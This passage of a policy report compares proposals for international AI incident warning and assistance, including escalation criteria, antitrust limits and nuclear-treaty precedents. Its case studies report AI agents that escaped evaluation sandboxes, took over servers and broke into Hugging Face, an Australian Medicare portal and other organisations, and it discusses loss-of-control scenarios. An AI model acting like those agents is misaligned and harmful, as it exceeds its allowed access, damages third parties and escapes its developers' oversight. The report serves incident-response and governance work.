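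In the hospital case, a register would give country B's officials a list of developers to call, but they couldn't tell from it whose agent had caused the outage. The duty to report would matter more, because the company's engineer would know which authority to inform when she noticed the odd log entries. The IDAIS statement sets no deadline for reports and doesn't commit members to sending experts or lending anything.

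China might accept the domestic duties more readily than a foreign inspection. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* finds that leading AI developers' safety policies, which combine tests for dangerous capabilities with measures planned in advance, fit closely with the prevention and warning phases of China's emergency framework. A Chinese authority could therefore set tripwires without adopting a wholly foreign system. Reporting a Chinese model's failures to an international body would be a much bigger concession.

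Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a treaty whose duties begin when a model's training passes a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. The international proposals they review put the first threshold anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, and the EU's AI Act uses 10^25. Scholefield and colleagues would let AI safety institutes set the threshold and revise it as developers learn to train capable models with less computation.

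Once a model crossed the threshold, public auditors with access to its inner workings would test it periodically during development. Accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and management. If the institutes decided that the model posed an unacceptable risk, the developer's government would have to ensure that work on it paused. Cloud companies would report how much computation their customers used, and governments would check compliance by tracking chip sales, looking for undeclared data centres and inspecting sites. Scholefield and colleagues say that the treaty would be effective only if both the United States and China joined.

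Of the two conditions, computation is easier to judge because it can be measured. Judging "unacceptable risk" depends on tests that, as Britain's AI Security Institute has acknowledged, cannot certify a system as safe. Small changes in a question's wording can also change the results considerably. A government under pressure from its leading AI company would therefore have plenty of technical grounds for disputing an order to pause.

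This conditional treaty is quite different from a mutual-aid agreement. If the agent in the hospital case ran on a model above the threshold, the treaty would have required audits while the company was developing the model. If the model passed and the agent still broke into the hospital network, the treaty would not require anyone to send country B engineers, logs or chips. The obligations are also one-sided. Countries in a mutual-aid agreement promise help partly because they may need it themselves, whereas a treaty on training large models restricts only the few countries that have them. This is why some of the researchers Scholefield and colleagues review would offer other incentives, such as access to markets for AI products or a share of the technology's benefits.

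Scholefield and colleagues admit that people may act only when they see concrete harm. They recommend that governments require companies to report incidents and enable citizens to report them too, partly to build support for a treaty. In practice, incident reporting would come before the treaty, even though the treaty is about prevention.

### What American officials asked for in an exercise

RAND, an American research organisation, has studied how prepared governments are for loss of control, in which human oversight fails to restrain an autonomous AI system. Its report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear threshold for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. Gomez and Machado try to fill this gap with eight criteria. The RAND report recommends that governments and developers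 agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it, and that developers write and practise procedures for escalating an alarm. It also calls for closer coordination across borders among developers, AI institutes and government departments, and suggests that governments consider making incident reports compulsory.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise, begun in spring 2025, that tested what officials might want in an emergency. Participants played members of the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the American president on national security, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. By the researchers' count, 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, including seven principals, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The share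 of officials ranged from one of 12 people in the third group to everyone in the fourth.

In the first half, a cyberattack had hit vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was behind them. In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread around the world and were taking over factories.

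Participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI agent was acting on its own, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks. Smith and colleagues point out that the United States could hardly mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time.

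All four groups concluded that fighting the agents would require cooperation with other countries, including China. They wanted plans for bringing in other governments quickly and a back channel to Beijing, set up beforehand so that both sides would be familiar with the threat. One group said the agents might have compromised ordinary telecommunications, so officials would need a separate, secure way to talk. Participants also noted that the government would need help from domestic and foreign companies to study the agents or shut down the affected robots, since most AI expertise was in private companies and many of the robots might be imports.

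The exercise is useful evidence of what American officials and analysts would ask for, but weaker evidence that a channel would work. Nobody played the Chinese government or an AI developer, so the exercise couldn't test what would happen if either lied or refused to answer a call. The threat also became global in the second half of the scenario, which made participants rather likely to favor international cooperation. The finding that their response depended on attribution is more convincing, because they had to choose before they knew who or what was responsible.

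It also suggests that the channel would be most useful earlier than participants asked for it. Participants raised the idea after learning that AI agents were responsible, but the danger of a mistake was greatest in the first half, when some were considering action against China. At that stage, an American official would need to ask Beijing whether it was also under attack and compare technical evidence. A channel limited to announcing one's own incidents would not help much with that.

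The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, has proposed an "AI red phone" between the United States and China for urgent safety concerns. It also wants them to define a "genuine security threat" from advanced AI that would lead both to slow development. The channel that the two countries announced in September 2026 partly meets the first request. The definition would go further because it would tie a warning to an action that each side had to take.

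### A plan run by the United Nations

In *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, Jon Truby thinks governments already have most of the legal tools for a response and need to agree how to use them. He points to the health regulations, the nuclear accident treaties, the rules that let emergency satellite equipment across borders, and the round-the-clock contact points that police forces use for cybercrime. In *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, he adds general principles of international law, such as a state's duty to prevent harm beyond its borders.

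Truby would combine these into a plan with five parts:

- common triggers and a severity scale, which also cover cases where officials have only a credible suspicion that AI is involved;
- a global coordinator who can call governments together quickly, with support from technical, police and disaster specialists;
- compatible reporting systems, so that countries and companies can exchange essential information within minutes;
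- authenticated means of communication that don't depend on the internet, such as radio;
- a list of measures for containing the damage, such as slowing down high-risk AI services or running infrastructure by hand.

He would place the plan under the United Nations because an AI emergency would cross alliance borders and countries without advanced AI would need technical help. Each government would name a 24-hour AI emergency contact, check whether its emergency powers cover AI infrastructure, and hold joint exercises with other countries.

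The reporting target is ambitious. Being able to pass on a report within minutes helps little if the company takes weeks to decide to send one, as OpenAI did after the Medicare breach. Truby also doesn't say what happens if a developer or its government ignores the coordinator, or which countries would provide the technical help. A workable plan would probably need the UN to receive requests and the network of AI institutes that Wilkinson and colleagues favour to supply the experts.

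### Promises between developers

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI made the promise because it was worried that developers would race to build AGI. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

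Under its charter, OpenAI would assist a rival that was succeeding, but an accident, such as the failure of a hospital's systems, would not trigger that help. OpenAI would decide for itself whether the rival was safety-conscious and had a good enough chance of success, and a company would rarely be eager to reach either conclusion about a competitor. The charter sets no minimum amount of help, and no other developer has to help OpenAI in return.

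*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes a more reciprocal scheme in which developers would test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack. If a model failed, its developer would pause certain work on it and notify the other developers, who would pause related work. They would then study the capability, add safeguards, and resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds.

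Alaga and Schuett describe four ways for AI developers to coordinate pauses when a model fails its tests. Each developer could pause voluntarily, under public pressure. Developers could sign a collective agreement. They could all hire the same auditor and agree to pause when any one of their models failed its tests. Or governments could require the tests and pauses by law. The scheme improves on OpenAI's promise in one respect, because a failed test is easier to establish than a rival's chances of success. But it would help only other developers and, indirectly, the public, and would not provide engineers to victims such as a hospital that an AI agent had already broken into.

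A pause also puts participants at a greater disadvantage when some rivals do not join. The Center for American Progress reports that Bessent dismissed the idea in September 2026, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". Even an agreement among all American developers would not answer that objection. Wilkinson and colleagues, who want companies to agree on their roles in a crisis, concede that conditions for such protocols are highly unfavourable. They suggest presenting the protocols as a neutral arrangement for gathering evidence and keeping services stable, in which all the companies have a commercial interest.

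### Would coordination break antitrust law?

Competition law is another obstacle. Section 1 of America's Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty has a similar rule. If the leading AI companies agreed to stop developing or releasing certain models, customers would have fewer products to choose from, and a court might treat the agreement as a cartel. In the United States, private parties who win antitrust cases can collect three times their losses. Alaga and Schuett single out antitrust as a major obstacle to their scheme.

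AI developers who agreed to stop racing each other for the sake of safety might not be able to defend the agreement on those grounds. In 1978 the US Supreme Court heard a rather similar argument from an engineers' society that had barred its members from competitive bidding. The society said that price competition would lead to careless work and endanger the public. The court rejected that defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and a trade body could not decide otherwise for its own industry.

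The legal risk depends on the version of the scheme. A developer that announces its own conditions for pausing, and decides alone when it has met them, has made no agreement with anyone, but it has no assurance that rivals will follow. A shared auditor would keep confidential information away from competitors, but the companies would still have agreed to obey the auditor's signal, so the legal risk would remain. A law requiring the pause is the safest option because the companies would be following a government order.

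The US government could also sponsor an agreement without a new law. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets it organise voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, which includes emergency preparedness. Participants gain a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used Section 708 in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. The Attorney General must first find that no agreement less restrictive of competition would achieve the purpose, and the procedure takes time, so the government would need to prepare an AI agreement before an incident. The antitrust defence applies only under American law, so European regulators could still object.

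The antitrust objection is much weaker for warnings and technical help than for pauses. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A company that gives a hospital its agent's logs, or lends engineers to clean up, isn't reducing competition. Lawyers would need to examine proposals to pool compute more closely, because cloud companies could use pooling to learn each other's prices and spare capacity.

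### Who would owe what

The proposals differ most in whether an incident or a measurement taken during a model's development triggers a duty.

| Proposal | Who acts | What starts the duty | Help owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf agreement (Wilkinson and colleagues) | States, mainly through existing bodies | A crisis, once governments adopt the draft | Allied expert teams suggested, but no duty to send them |
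| Emergency preparedness agreements (IDAIS) | National AI safety authorities and an international body | Joining, for preparation; incidents and tripwires, for further action | A joint contingency plan with unspecified contents |
| Conditional treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | States, AI institutes and developers | Training above a compute threshold; a finding of unacceptable risk, for a pause | None |
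| Escalation procedures (Somani and colleagues) | Developers, AI institutes and governments | Criteria that governments and developers have yet to agree | Coordination, without defined help |
| Back channel to China (exercise by Smith and colleagues) | United States and China | A rogue AI agent | Coordination, without defined help |
| AI red phone (Center for American Progress) | United States and China | An urgent safety concern | Contact only |
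| UN emergency plan (Truby) | States and a UN coordinator | Agreed triggers, including credible suspicion | Technical help for countries that lack capacity, with no provider named |
| OpenAI's charter | OpenAI | A safety-conscious rival close to AGI | Assistance to the rival, on terms set case by case |
| Coordinated pausing | Developers | A model failing a test for dangerous capabilities | Notice to other developers and a pause, but no help for victims |

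Truby's plan would start soonest for the hospital in country B, because hospital staff could ask for help on suspicion alone. The company in country A would be best able to respond because it has the logs and the engineers, but none of these proposals would clearly oblige it to send them.

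## When should an AI incident set off an international response?

The hospital in country B would want help as soon as its staff suspected an AI system, but foreign governments can't mobilise for every outage. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed method so far for deciding which incidents deserve a response. It is the full version of the proposal that Gomez and Machado summarised. Gomez, Ball and colleagues compared the EU's and California's reporting rules with incident systems in health, finance, cybersecurity, aviation and nuclear power, and cut 27 candidate criteria down to eight.

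An assessor who applies the criteria reaches one of three results. "Escalate" means mobilising other countries, "alert" means passing on information or offering limited support, and "discard" means no international action. Gomez and colleagues leave open which institution would do the assessing.

### The eight criteria in order

The first two criteria are filters. For criterion 1, the assessor judges whether an AI system helped cause the incident and records high, medium or low confidence in that judgement. A doubtful case stays under consideration while investigators gather evidence, and is dropped only when they are fairly sure that AI played no part. For criterion 2, the assessor checks whether the incident falls in an excluded field. Military AI could be one, but Gomez and colleagues say they exclude none.

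Criterion 3 contains the immediate triggers. The assessor escalates at once, without waiting for harm, if any of these has happened:

- an AI system has given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- someone has taken the weights of a model that could significantly help people misuse it, and nobody has confirmed that the leak is contained;
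- the developer has no confirmed ability to correct or shut down a system or a network of agents.

In all three situations there is little time to act, severe and permanent harm is likely, and no single party can see both the danger and its effects. For instance, a developer might notice that its weights had been stolen but would probably never see what the thief did with them.

Under criterion 4, the assessor looks for related incidents. Incidents count as related if they share a technical cause, such as the same model, and happened within about 30 days of each other. The window is 60 days for incidents that share a setting, such as companion chatbots, and 90 days for similar behaviour in different models. The assessor then adds up the harm from the whole cluster.

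Criterion 5 covers harm that has already occurred. The assessor first checks the harm against ten categories, including physical injury, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms, and then rates it on a five-level scale adapted from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI Risk Repository. A rating of 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic") in any one category is enough to escalate. This threshold is meant to catch incidents well below California's definition of a catastrophic risk, which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

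Criterion 6 covers less severe incidents that may still need a response because they cross borders. The assessor escalates if harm is confirmed in two or more countries. If the harm is still spreading across borders, the assessor escalates when stopping it requires action abroad or the damage is irreversible, and otherwise sends an alert.

Criterion 7 covers permanent damage in one country that has consequences elsewhere. Gomez and colleagues express permanence as a number, *D*, from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (nothing recoverable). The assessor estimates *D* separately for stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the system, repairing the technology, and restoring institutions and public trust. Since nobody knows *D* at the start, the assessor uses the highest value that fits the first reports. The economic argument for this is that a government can relax a precaution later but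 can't undo permanent harm.

The last criterion covers near misses. The assessor sends an alert if the incident would have reached level 4 or 5 had no one stopped it, and if the same failure could plausibly affect other developers or countries. The assessor discards any incident that meets none of the criteria.

Gomez and colleagues left out intent because officials can rarely establish it early on. An assessor could therefore escalate the hospital outage before anyone knew whether it was an accident or an attack.

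The outcome in that case would depend heavily on timing. While the agent is running and nobody knows whose it is, no developer can confirm that it can shut the agent down, so criterion 3 arguably applies. If the engineer in country A then switches the agent off, the harm is confined to country B and has stopped spreading. A booking outage may not reach level 4, so the incident would then produce an alert at most. The hospital cannot tell which situation it is in, because only the company can see whether the agent is running.

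### Ten real incidents

Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten incidents, five of which they escalated.

| Incident | Result | Deciding criterion |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers' use of Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage in several countries | Escalate | Severity (5) |
| Sexualised images of real people, including children, made with xAI's Grok | Escalate | Spread to at least 12 countries (6) |
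| Exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss (8) |
| Psychological harm among chatbot users | Escalate | Spread across borders (6) |
| An AI agent's public attack on a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert | Near miss (8) |
| Alleged plot to use the poison ricin in India | Discard | No established AI involvement (1) |
| Israeli military systems for choosing targets | Discard | Military exclusion (2) |
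| OpenAI's alleged failure to alert police to a user who later carried out a school shooting in Canada | Discard | AI not among the causes (1) |
| Influence campaign funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalate | Combined severity of a cluster (4 and 5) |
| Russian-linked disinformation planted for AI models to learn from | Escalate | Combined severity of a cluster (4 and 5) |

They also changed details of the incidents to see when the result would change. If an AI model had helped with the ricin plot, for example, criterion 3 would have applied immediately. If criminals had used the login tokens exposed at Moltbook to move money, the alert would have become an escalation.

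The criteria produced plausible results on known cases, but the exercise is a weak test of how they would work in an emergency. The people who wrote the criteria also applied them, after the events and without time pressure. None of the ten real incidents met criterion 3, so the immediate triggers, which matter most for catastrophic risks, have been tested only on hypothetical variants.

The paper's own scoring isn't always consistent either. Gomez and colleagues rate the combined harm from the Grok images at level 3 in one place and at level 4 or 5 in another. They say that no field is excluded, but they discard the Israeli targeting systems as military and suggest referring such cases to another body. They acknowledge that this was probably the most severe of the ten incidents. If the scale's designers can rate the same case a level or more apart, assessors in Washington and Beijing would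 probably differ further.

### How serious incidents get missed

Many existing rules, including most of California's, require confirmed harm, which the developer may never see. Gomez and colleagues would instead base triggers on what the developer can observe, such as the theft of a model's weights.

Rules that treat each incident separately miss harm that builds up across many incidents. At the peak, Grok users were generating around 6,700 sexualised images an hour. An assessor who judged each image separately might record every one as a fairly minor incident.

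Legal wording can also cause delay. One of the EU's definitions of a serious incident is an infringement of obligations "intended to protect fundamental rights". An engineer on duty cannot measure such an infringement, so Gomez and colleagues want regulators to agree on measurable substitutes before an incident.

Some harms have no clear beginning. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Because people use the chatbot worldwide, criterion 6 would be met every week, and the constant alarm would be useless. Gomez and colleagues propose using a method from banks, which expect some fraud and raise the alarm when losses increase abnormally. Developers would first have to count the same things in the same way, which they don't currently do.

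Better criteria would not solve the problem of access to evidence. Developers see most dangers first but have the least incentive to report them. No single developer can detect a pattern across several companies, and journalists and intelligence agencies, rather than developers, uncovered the Russian campaigns. Criterion 6 also depends partly on whether the affected country can cope alone, which nobody can determine quickly. Under the International Health Regulations, 196 countries report on their capacity every year, but AI has no equivalent.

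### A formula or a decision by officials

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) recommends choosing between automatic triggers and decisions by officials according to the cause of the incident. For accidents, such as AI systems interacting too fast for people to supervise, he proposes automatic "circuit-breakers" like the rules that halt trading when share prices plunge. Against an AI system that is deliberately resisting control, he proposes escalating measures that officials authorise one by one, because an adversary could adapt to a fixed response. But responders may not know which kind of incident they are facing, as happened to Hugging Face in July.

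Public health has tried both methods. Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations, which came into force in 2007, contains a short decision instrument for national officials. A few diseases, including smallpox and SARS, must always be reported, which Gomez and colleagues took as a model for their immediate triggers. For other events, officials answer four questions:

- Is the public health impact serious?
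- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

Officials must report an event to WHO if at least two of the answers are "yes". They have 48 hours to assess the event and another 24 to report it. An event can qualify without a minimum number of deaths or proof of its cause. Country B's hospital outage would probably meet a similar test because it was serious and unexpected.

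After receiving the report, WHO's director-general hears from a committee of experts and decides whether to declare an international emergency. Relying on judgement lets WHO weigh evidence that a preset formula would leave out, but it can be slow. WHO announced an Ebola outbreak in Guinea in March 2014 but did not declare an emergency until 8 August, when almost 1,000 people had died in West Africa.

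The World Bank tried a formula with its Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, set up after that outbreak. In 2017 it sold bonds and related contracts that provided up to $425 million of insurance. Investors earned interest, but if a pandemic met certain conditions, their money would go to poor countries. For a coronavirus, the insurance could pay at most about $196 million, and only if at least 12 weeks had passed since the start of the outbreak, deaths had reached set numbers in more than one eligible country, and cases were still growing.

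WHO received the first reports of what became COVID-19 on 31 December 2019 and declared an emergency on 30 January 2020. On 17 April, 78 days after the declaration, the facility's outside modelling firm confirmed that the conditions for payment had been met. By then COVID-19 had killed more than 140,000 people worldwide. The facility divided the money among 64 of the poorest countries.

The formula's effect was clearer in an earlier Ebola outbreak, which killed more than 2,200 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo from 2018 to 2020. The insurance paid nothing because no second country had recorded at least 20 deaths. Officials sent about $60 million to the response from the facility's smaller cash fund, which they could release at their discretion.

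The World Bank set such rigid conditions because investors were unlikely to buy the bonds if officials could decide when to take their money. An owner of computing power might likewise want a precise trigger before promising to release chips. But under its formula, the facility could pay out only after the disease had spread and killed people, the same fault Gomez and colleagues found in AI rules.

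Annex 2 is the better model for warnings. Its questions are simple enough to answer within days, and a mistaken report does relatively little harm. Officials should decide whether to take more disruptive steps, such as shutting down networks or diverting chips from hospitals and businesses. They could still agree on a deadline, so that they could not postpone the decision for months just because they were unsure.

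### How likely must the threat be?

A simple rule shows how much evidence a warning needs. Suppose that a warning saves *B* if the threat is real and costs *C* if it is not, and that the threat is real with probability *p*. On average, warning saves *pB* and costs (1 − *p*)*C*. It is worth sending when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or, rearranged, when

*p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*).

If *B* is 1,000 and *C* is 10, the threshold is 10/1,010, or about 1 percent. A government following this rule should warn others even when it is almost sure that nothing is wrong. About 100 in every 101 warnings sent right at the threshold would be false alarms, but sending them would still be correct.

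The more a needless action would cost, the more likely the threat should be before officials take it. If shutting down a network needlessly would cost 500 rather than 10, officials should wait until the threat is about 33 percent likely. The same incident can therefore justify a warning on Monday but not a shutdown until Thursday, when the evidence is stronger.

*B* is hard to estimate for AI incidents because there are few past cases to learn from, and the damage could range from an embarrassing log entry to the failure of many hospitals. *B* also depends on the recipient, since a warning prevents no damage if nobody reads it and very little if the receiving country lacks the staff to act on it.

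The harm from a false alarm is no easier to estimate. A false alarm takes up engineers' time and may lower the developer's share price. It could also reveal a weakness to attackers or alarm a rival government. If false alarms lead recipients to ignore half of all later warnings, *B* falls from 1,000 to 500 and the threshold roughly doubles, to 2 percent.

The developer may also want to wait longer than everyone else before giving a warning. Suppose a false alarm does 10 units of harm, all of it to the developer, while a warning about a real threat prevents 1,000 units of harm, only 20 of which would fall on the developer. Considering only its own losses, the developer should wait until the threat is 33 percent likely (10/30), though other people would want a warning at 1 percent. This could explain why a company acting in good faith still waits to establish the facts. A standing arrangement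 can reduce the difference by keeping early reports confidential and not treating them as admissions of fault, as the EU's Code of Practice does.

A first warning can also be incomplete. Hugging Face published its initial notice on 16 July, before it had finished assessing the effects on customers and partners. It added a detailed account on 27 July and corrected a mistaken attribution to a third party on 30 July. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach considers the first notice's level of certainty appropriate for that stage.

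### The attack on Hugging Face

Three incidents of 2026 show where the time goes between an event and a warning.

| Incident | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to the victim | Notice to a government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Alert on 19 July, link to the attack found on 20 July | 20 July | Hugging Face had told law enforcement by 16 July |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Same email; Prime Minister's office and AI Safety Institute learned on 19 September |
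| Anthropic's evaluations | From April | By 30 July | No date established | No date established |

The Hugging Face case has the fullest record because OpenAI published a detailed chronology. The agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation inside an environment that was meant to be isolated from the internet. The main events were these:

- **27 June:** A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research environment. Staff traced it to the evaluation but decided that they did not need to stop it.
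- **5 July:** After another alert, staff found that agents had taken over an internal software server. OpenAI took it offline and told the software's maker the next day.
- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations.
- **11–13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing who was responsible, and said it had reported the matter to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.
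- **17 July:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether its own data had been affected. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July.)
- **19 July:** A new alert led OpenAI to start shutting down the evaluation.
- **20 July:** OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. The companies realised they were investigating the same incident.
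- **21 July:** OpenAI announced publicly that its models were responsible.

Hugging Face therefore learned who was behind the intrusion nine days after it began, or about ten by the count in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. By then it had already ended the attack on its own. An earlier warning would mainly have helped it investigate and would have helped other potential victims protect themselves.

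A standing arrangement could most easily have shortened the last few days. On 17 July the two companies were in contact, and each had part of the answer. Hugging Face's investigation had found the address of an OpenAI server, though the chronology does not say when. If Hugging Face had been able to send its technical evidence to a contact at every major developer who had to check it within a day, OpenAI might have found the match on 17 or 18 July. This would have required a channel for victims' questions as well as developers' warnings.

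The alerts before the attack are harder to judge. By 5 July OpenAI knew that agents had taken over one of its servers, and the chance that they would attack an outside company was surely above 1 percent. But nobody yet knew which company to warn. The most useful response would have been for OpenAI to keep the evaluation switched off. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

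An alert to other developers would still have made sense at that point. Under criterion 8, an assessor could have treated the server takeover as a near miss, since other companies run similar tests. OpenAI did warn the software's maker, which helped fix the flaw, but a warning about one product's flaw doesn't alert developers that agents are escaping from their tests.

The outside review by METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, covered only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It did not cover the staff decisions of 27 June and 5 July, so almost all the evidence on the best chance to stop the agents comes from OpenAI.

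For the period after the attack began, the result under the eight criteria depends on the wording of criterion 3. Gomez and colleagues summarize the trigger as a system that has "evaded the control of its frontier developer", which fits these agents well. But they ask assessors whether the developer lacks a confirmed ability to shut the system down. An assessor might answer no because OpenAI could stop the evaluation once it tried, and the case would then depend on how severe the damage was. The safer reading is that a developer cannot have a confirmed ability to stop an attack it doesn't know about.

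OpenAI's account of its initial response describes contacts with Hugging Face and suppliers, but none with a government. OpenAI has since promised internal triggers based on severity, covering behaviour such as attempts to get past boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. These triggers are an improvement because they don't depend on confirmed harm, but OpenAI would still decide when to notify the people affected.

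### The Medicare portal

OpenAI waited 29 days after documenting the Medicare breach to tell Services Australia, and its wish to know more was a poor reason for the delay. The alarm rule is for cases where the threat may not be real, but OpenAI knew by 12 August that its agent had entered the portal without permission. Australia would almost certainly have needed to know about the breach however serious it turned out to be.

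The eight criteria handle this case surprisingly badly. AI clearly caused the breach, but there is no sign that the breach met an immediate trigger or caused severe harm. The harm occurred in one country and had stopped spreading, so it doesn't meet criterion 6. There is no known permanent damage, so only the near-miss criterion is left. An alert would then depend on whether the assessor thought the agent could easily have reached patient records. An assessor who saw the case as only a breach of a statistics portal would discard it, and Australia would not be told.

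This happens because criterion 6 counts the countries that suffered harm, regardless of whether the developer and the victim are in different countries. A simple extra rule would fix the problem. A developer that finds its system has entered someone else's network without permission would have to tell the victim and a contact in the victim's government, however small the damage. The rule wouldn't require other countries to mobilise, and in this case they probably shouldn't.

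Criterion 4 could have helped in theory. OpenAI's agents committed the breach only 22 days before they attacked Hugging Face, so the two incidents might have formed a cluster if they had shared a technical cause. But OpenAI did not document the Medicare breach until August, when an assessor counting back 30 days would have missed the breach. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their test on the Russian campaigns, where evidence linking the incidents also came too late. The 30-day window should be based on when the incidents happened, and assessors should be able to reopen it.

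A standing arrangement might also have slightly shortened the 54 days before OpenAI documented the breach. It could require developers to search their past agent runs by a set deadline after any serious incident, giving priority to government and health systems.

### The breaches by Anthropic's models

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models (Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model) had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) adds that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

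If the earliest breach was in April, at least three months passed before the public heard of it. Those two dates alone don't show how much of that time passed before Anthropic noticed the breach and how much it spent investigating. An arrangement can set a deadline for the investigation, but only better monitoring can shorten the time it takes to notice a breach.

Under the eight criteria, the software package would be the most urgent part. If it was still running, or if the 15 systems were in more than one country, an assessor could escalate under criterion 6. If Anthropic had already contained it, the likely result would be an alert to other developers, because any of them could configure a test just as badly.

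OpenAI knew on 5 July that its agents had taken over a server during an evaluation, but it did not announce the wider problem until 21 July. A confidential alert on 5 July, perhaps through the Frontier Model Forum's existing agreement, could have given Anthropic a reason to check its own evaluations 16 days sooner. The alert would have helped less if Anthropic had already started checking.

The incidents at the two companies might also form one cluster under criterion 4, since different models showed similar behaviour within a few months. An assessor in early July could have seen this pattern only with confidential records from both developers, including records of breaches that OpenAI had not yet found.

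## How have agreements to warn and assist worked in other fields?

Australia learned of the Medicare breach only because OpenAI chose to send an email. The Soviet Union's neighbours similarly depended on Moscow for a warning when a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government told nobody abroad. Two days later, a worker's contaminated shoes set off a radiation alarm at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant about 1,100 kilometres away. Swedish scientists worked out from the wind and the mix of radioactive substances that the source was probably a Soviet reactor. When Swedish diplomats asked Moscow, officials first said they knew of no accident, but the government made a short public announcement that evening.

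When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, no treaty obliged the Soviet Union to warn other countries, and European governments had to decide whether milk and vegetables were safe without knowing how much radiation was still escaping. There was no agreed way to send help either. The best-known foreign helpers, a team of American bone-marrow specialists, reached Moscow through an oil executive's personal contacts.

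### Two treaties in five months

On 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl accident, governments meeting at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna adopted two conventions, one on notification and one on assistance. They could work this fast partly because the IAEA had already published guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting cross-border radioactive releases in 1985. The guidelines were technical advice that diplomats had not negotiated, and few governments had paid them much attention before Chernobyl.

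The negotiators also allowed the conventions to start with very few members. The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) came into force on 27 October 1986, because it needed the consent of only three states and got it on the day of adoption. The *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) followed on 26 February 1987. Membership grew later, and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 136 parties to the notification convention, including four international organisations. An AI agreement could also start with three countries, but they would have very little to report to each other if none of them had major AI developers.

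### What a state must report

The Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) covers any accident that has caused, or may cause, a release across a border "that could be of radiological safety significance for another State". It sets no measured threshold, so the government responsible for the reactor judges whether an accident qualifies. That government must then notify the IAEA and every country that may be affected "forthwith", giving the nature, time and, where appropriate, exact location of the accident. The IAEA informs the other parties.

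The government must promptly follow up with fuller information, including the cause, the expected course of the accident, weather conditions, radiation measurements and any steps to protect the public. It needs to send only what it has at the time, and then sends updates. The cause may be "assumed or established". The nuclear treaty therefore requires governments to share partial information, a lesson OpenAI's Jason Kwon also drew after the Medicare breach.

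Several other provisions would have helped Australia. Every party must name a contact point that is available at all times, and the IAEA keeps an up-to-date list of them. An affected country can ask the reporting government for more information, and that government must reply promptly, as far as is reasonably practicable. The treaty also covers accidents at private companies under a state's "jurisdiction or control". A similar AI treaty would have made the American government responsible for warning Australia about OpenAI's agent.

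The duty to report does not cover accidents involving nuclear weapons. Governments may report them if they wish, and the five main nuclear powers said in 1986 that they would. An AI agreement could probably include military systems only if reporting on them were similarly voluntary.

### How a request for help travels

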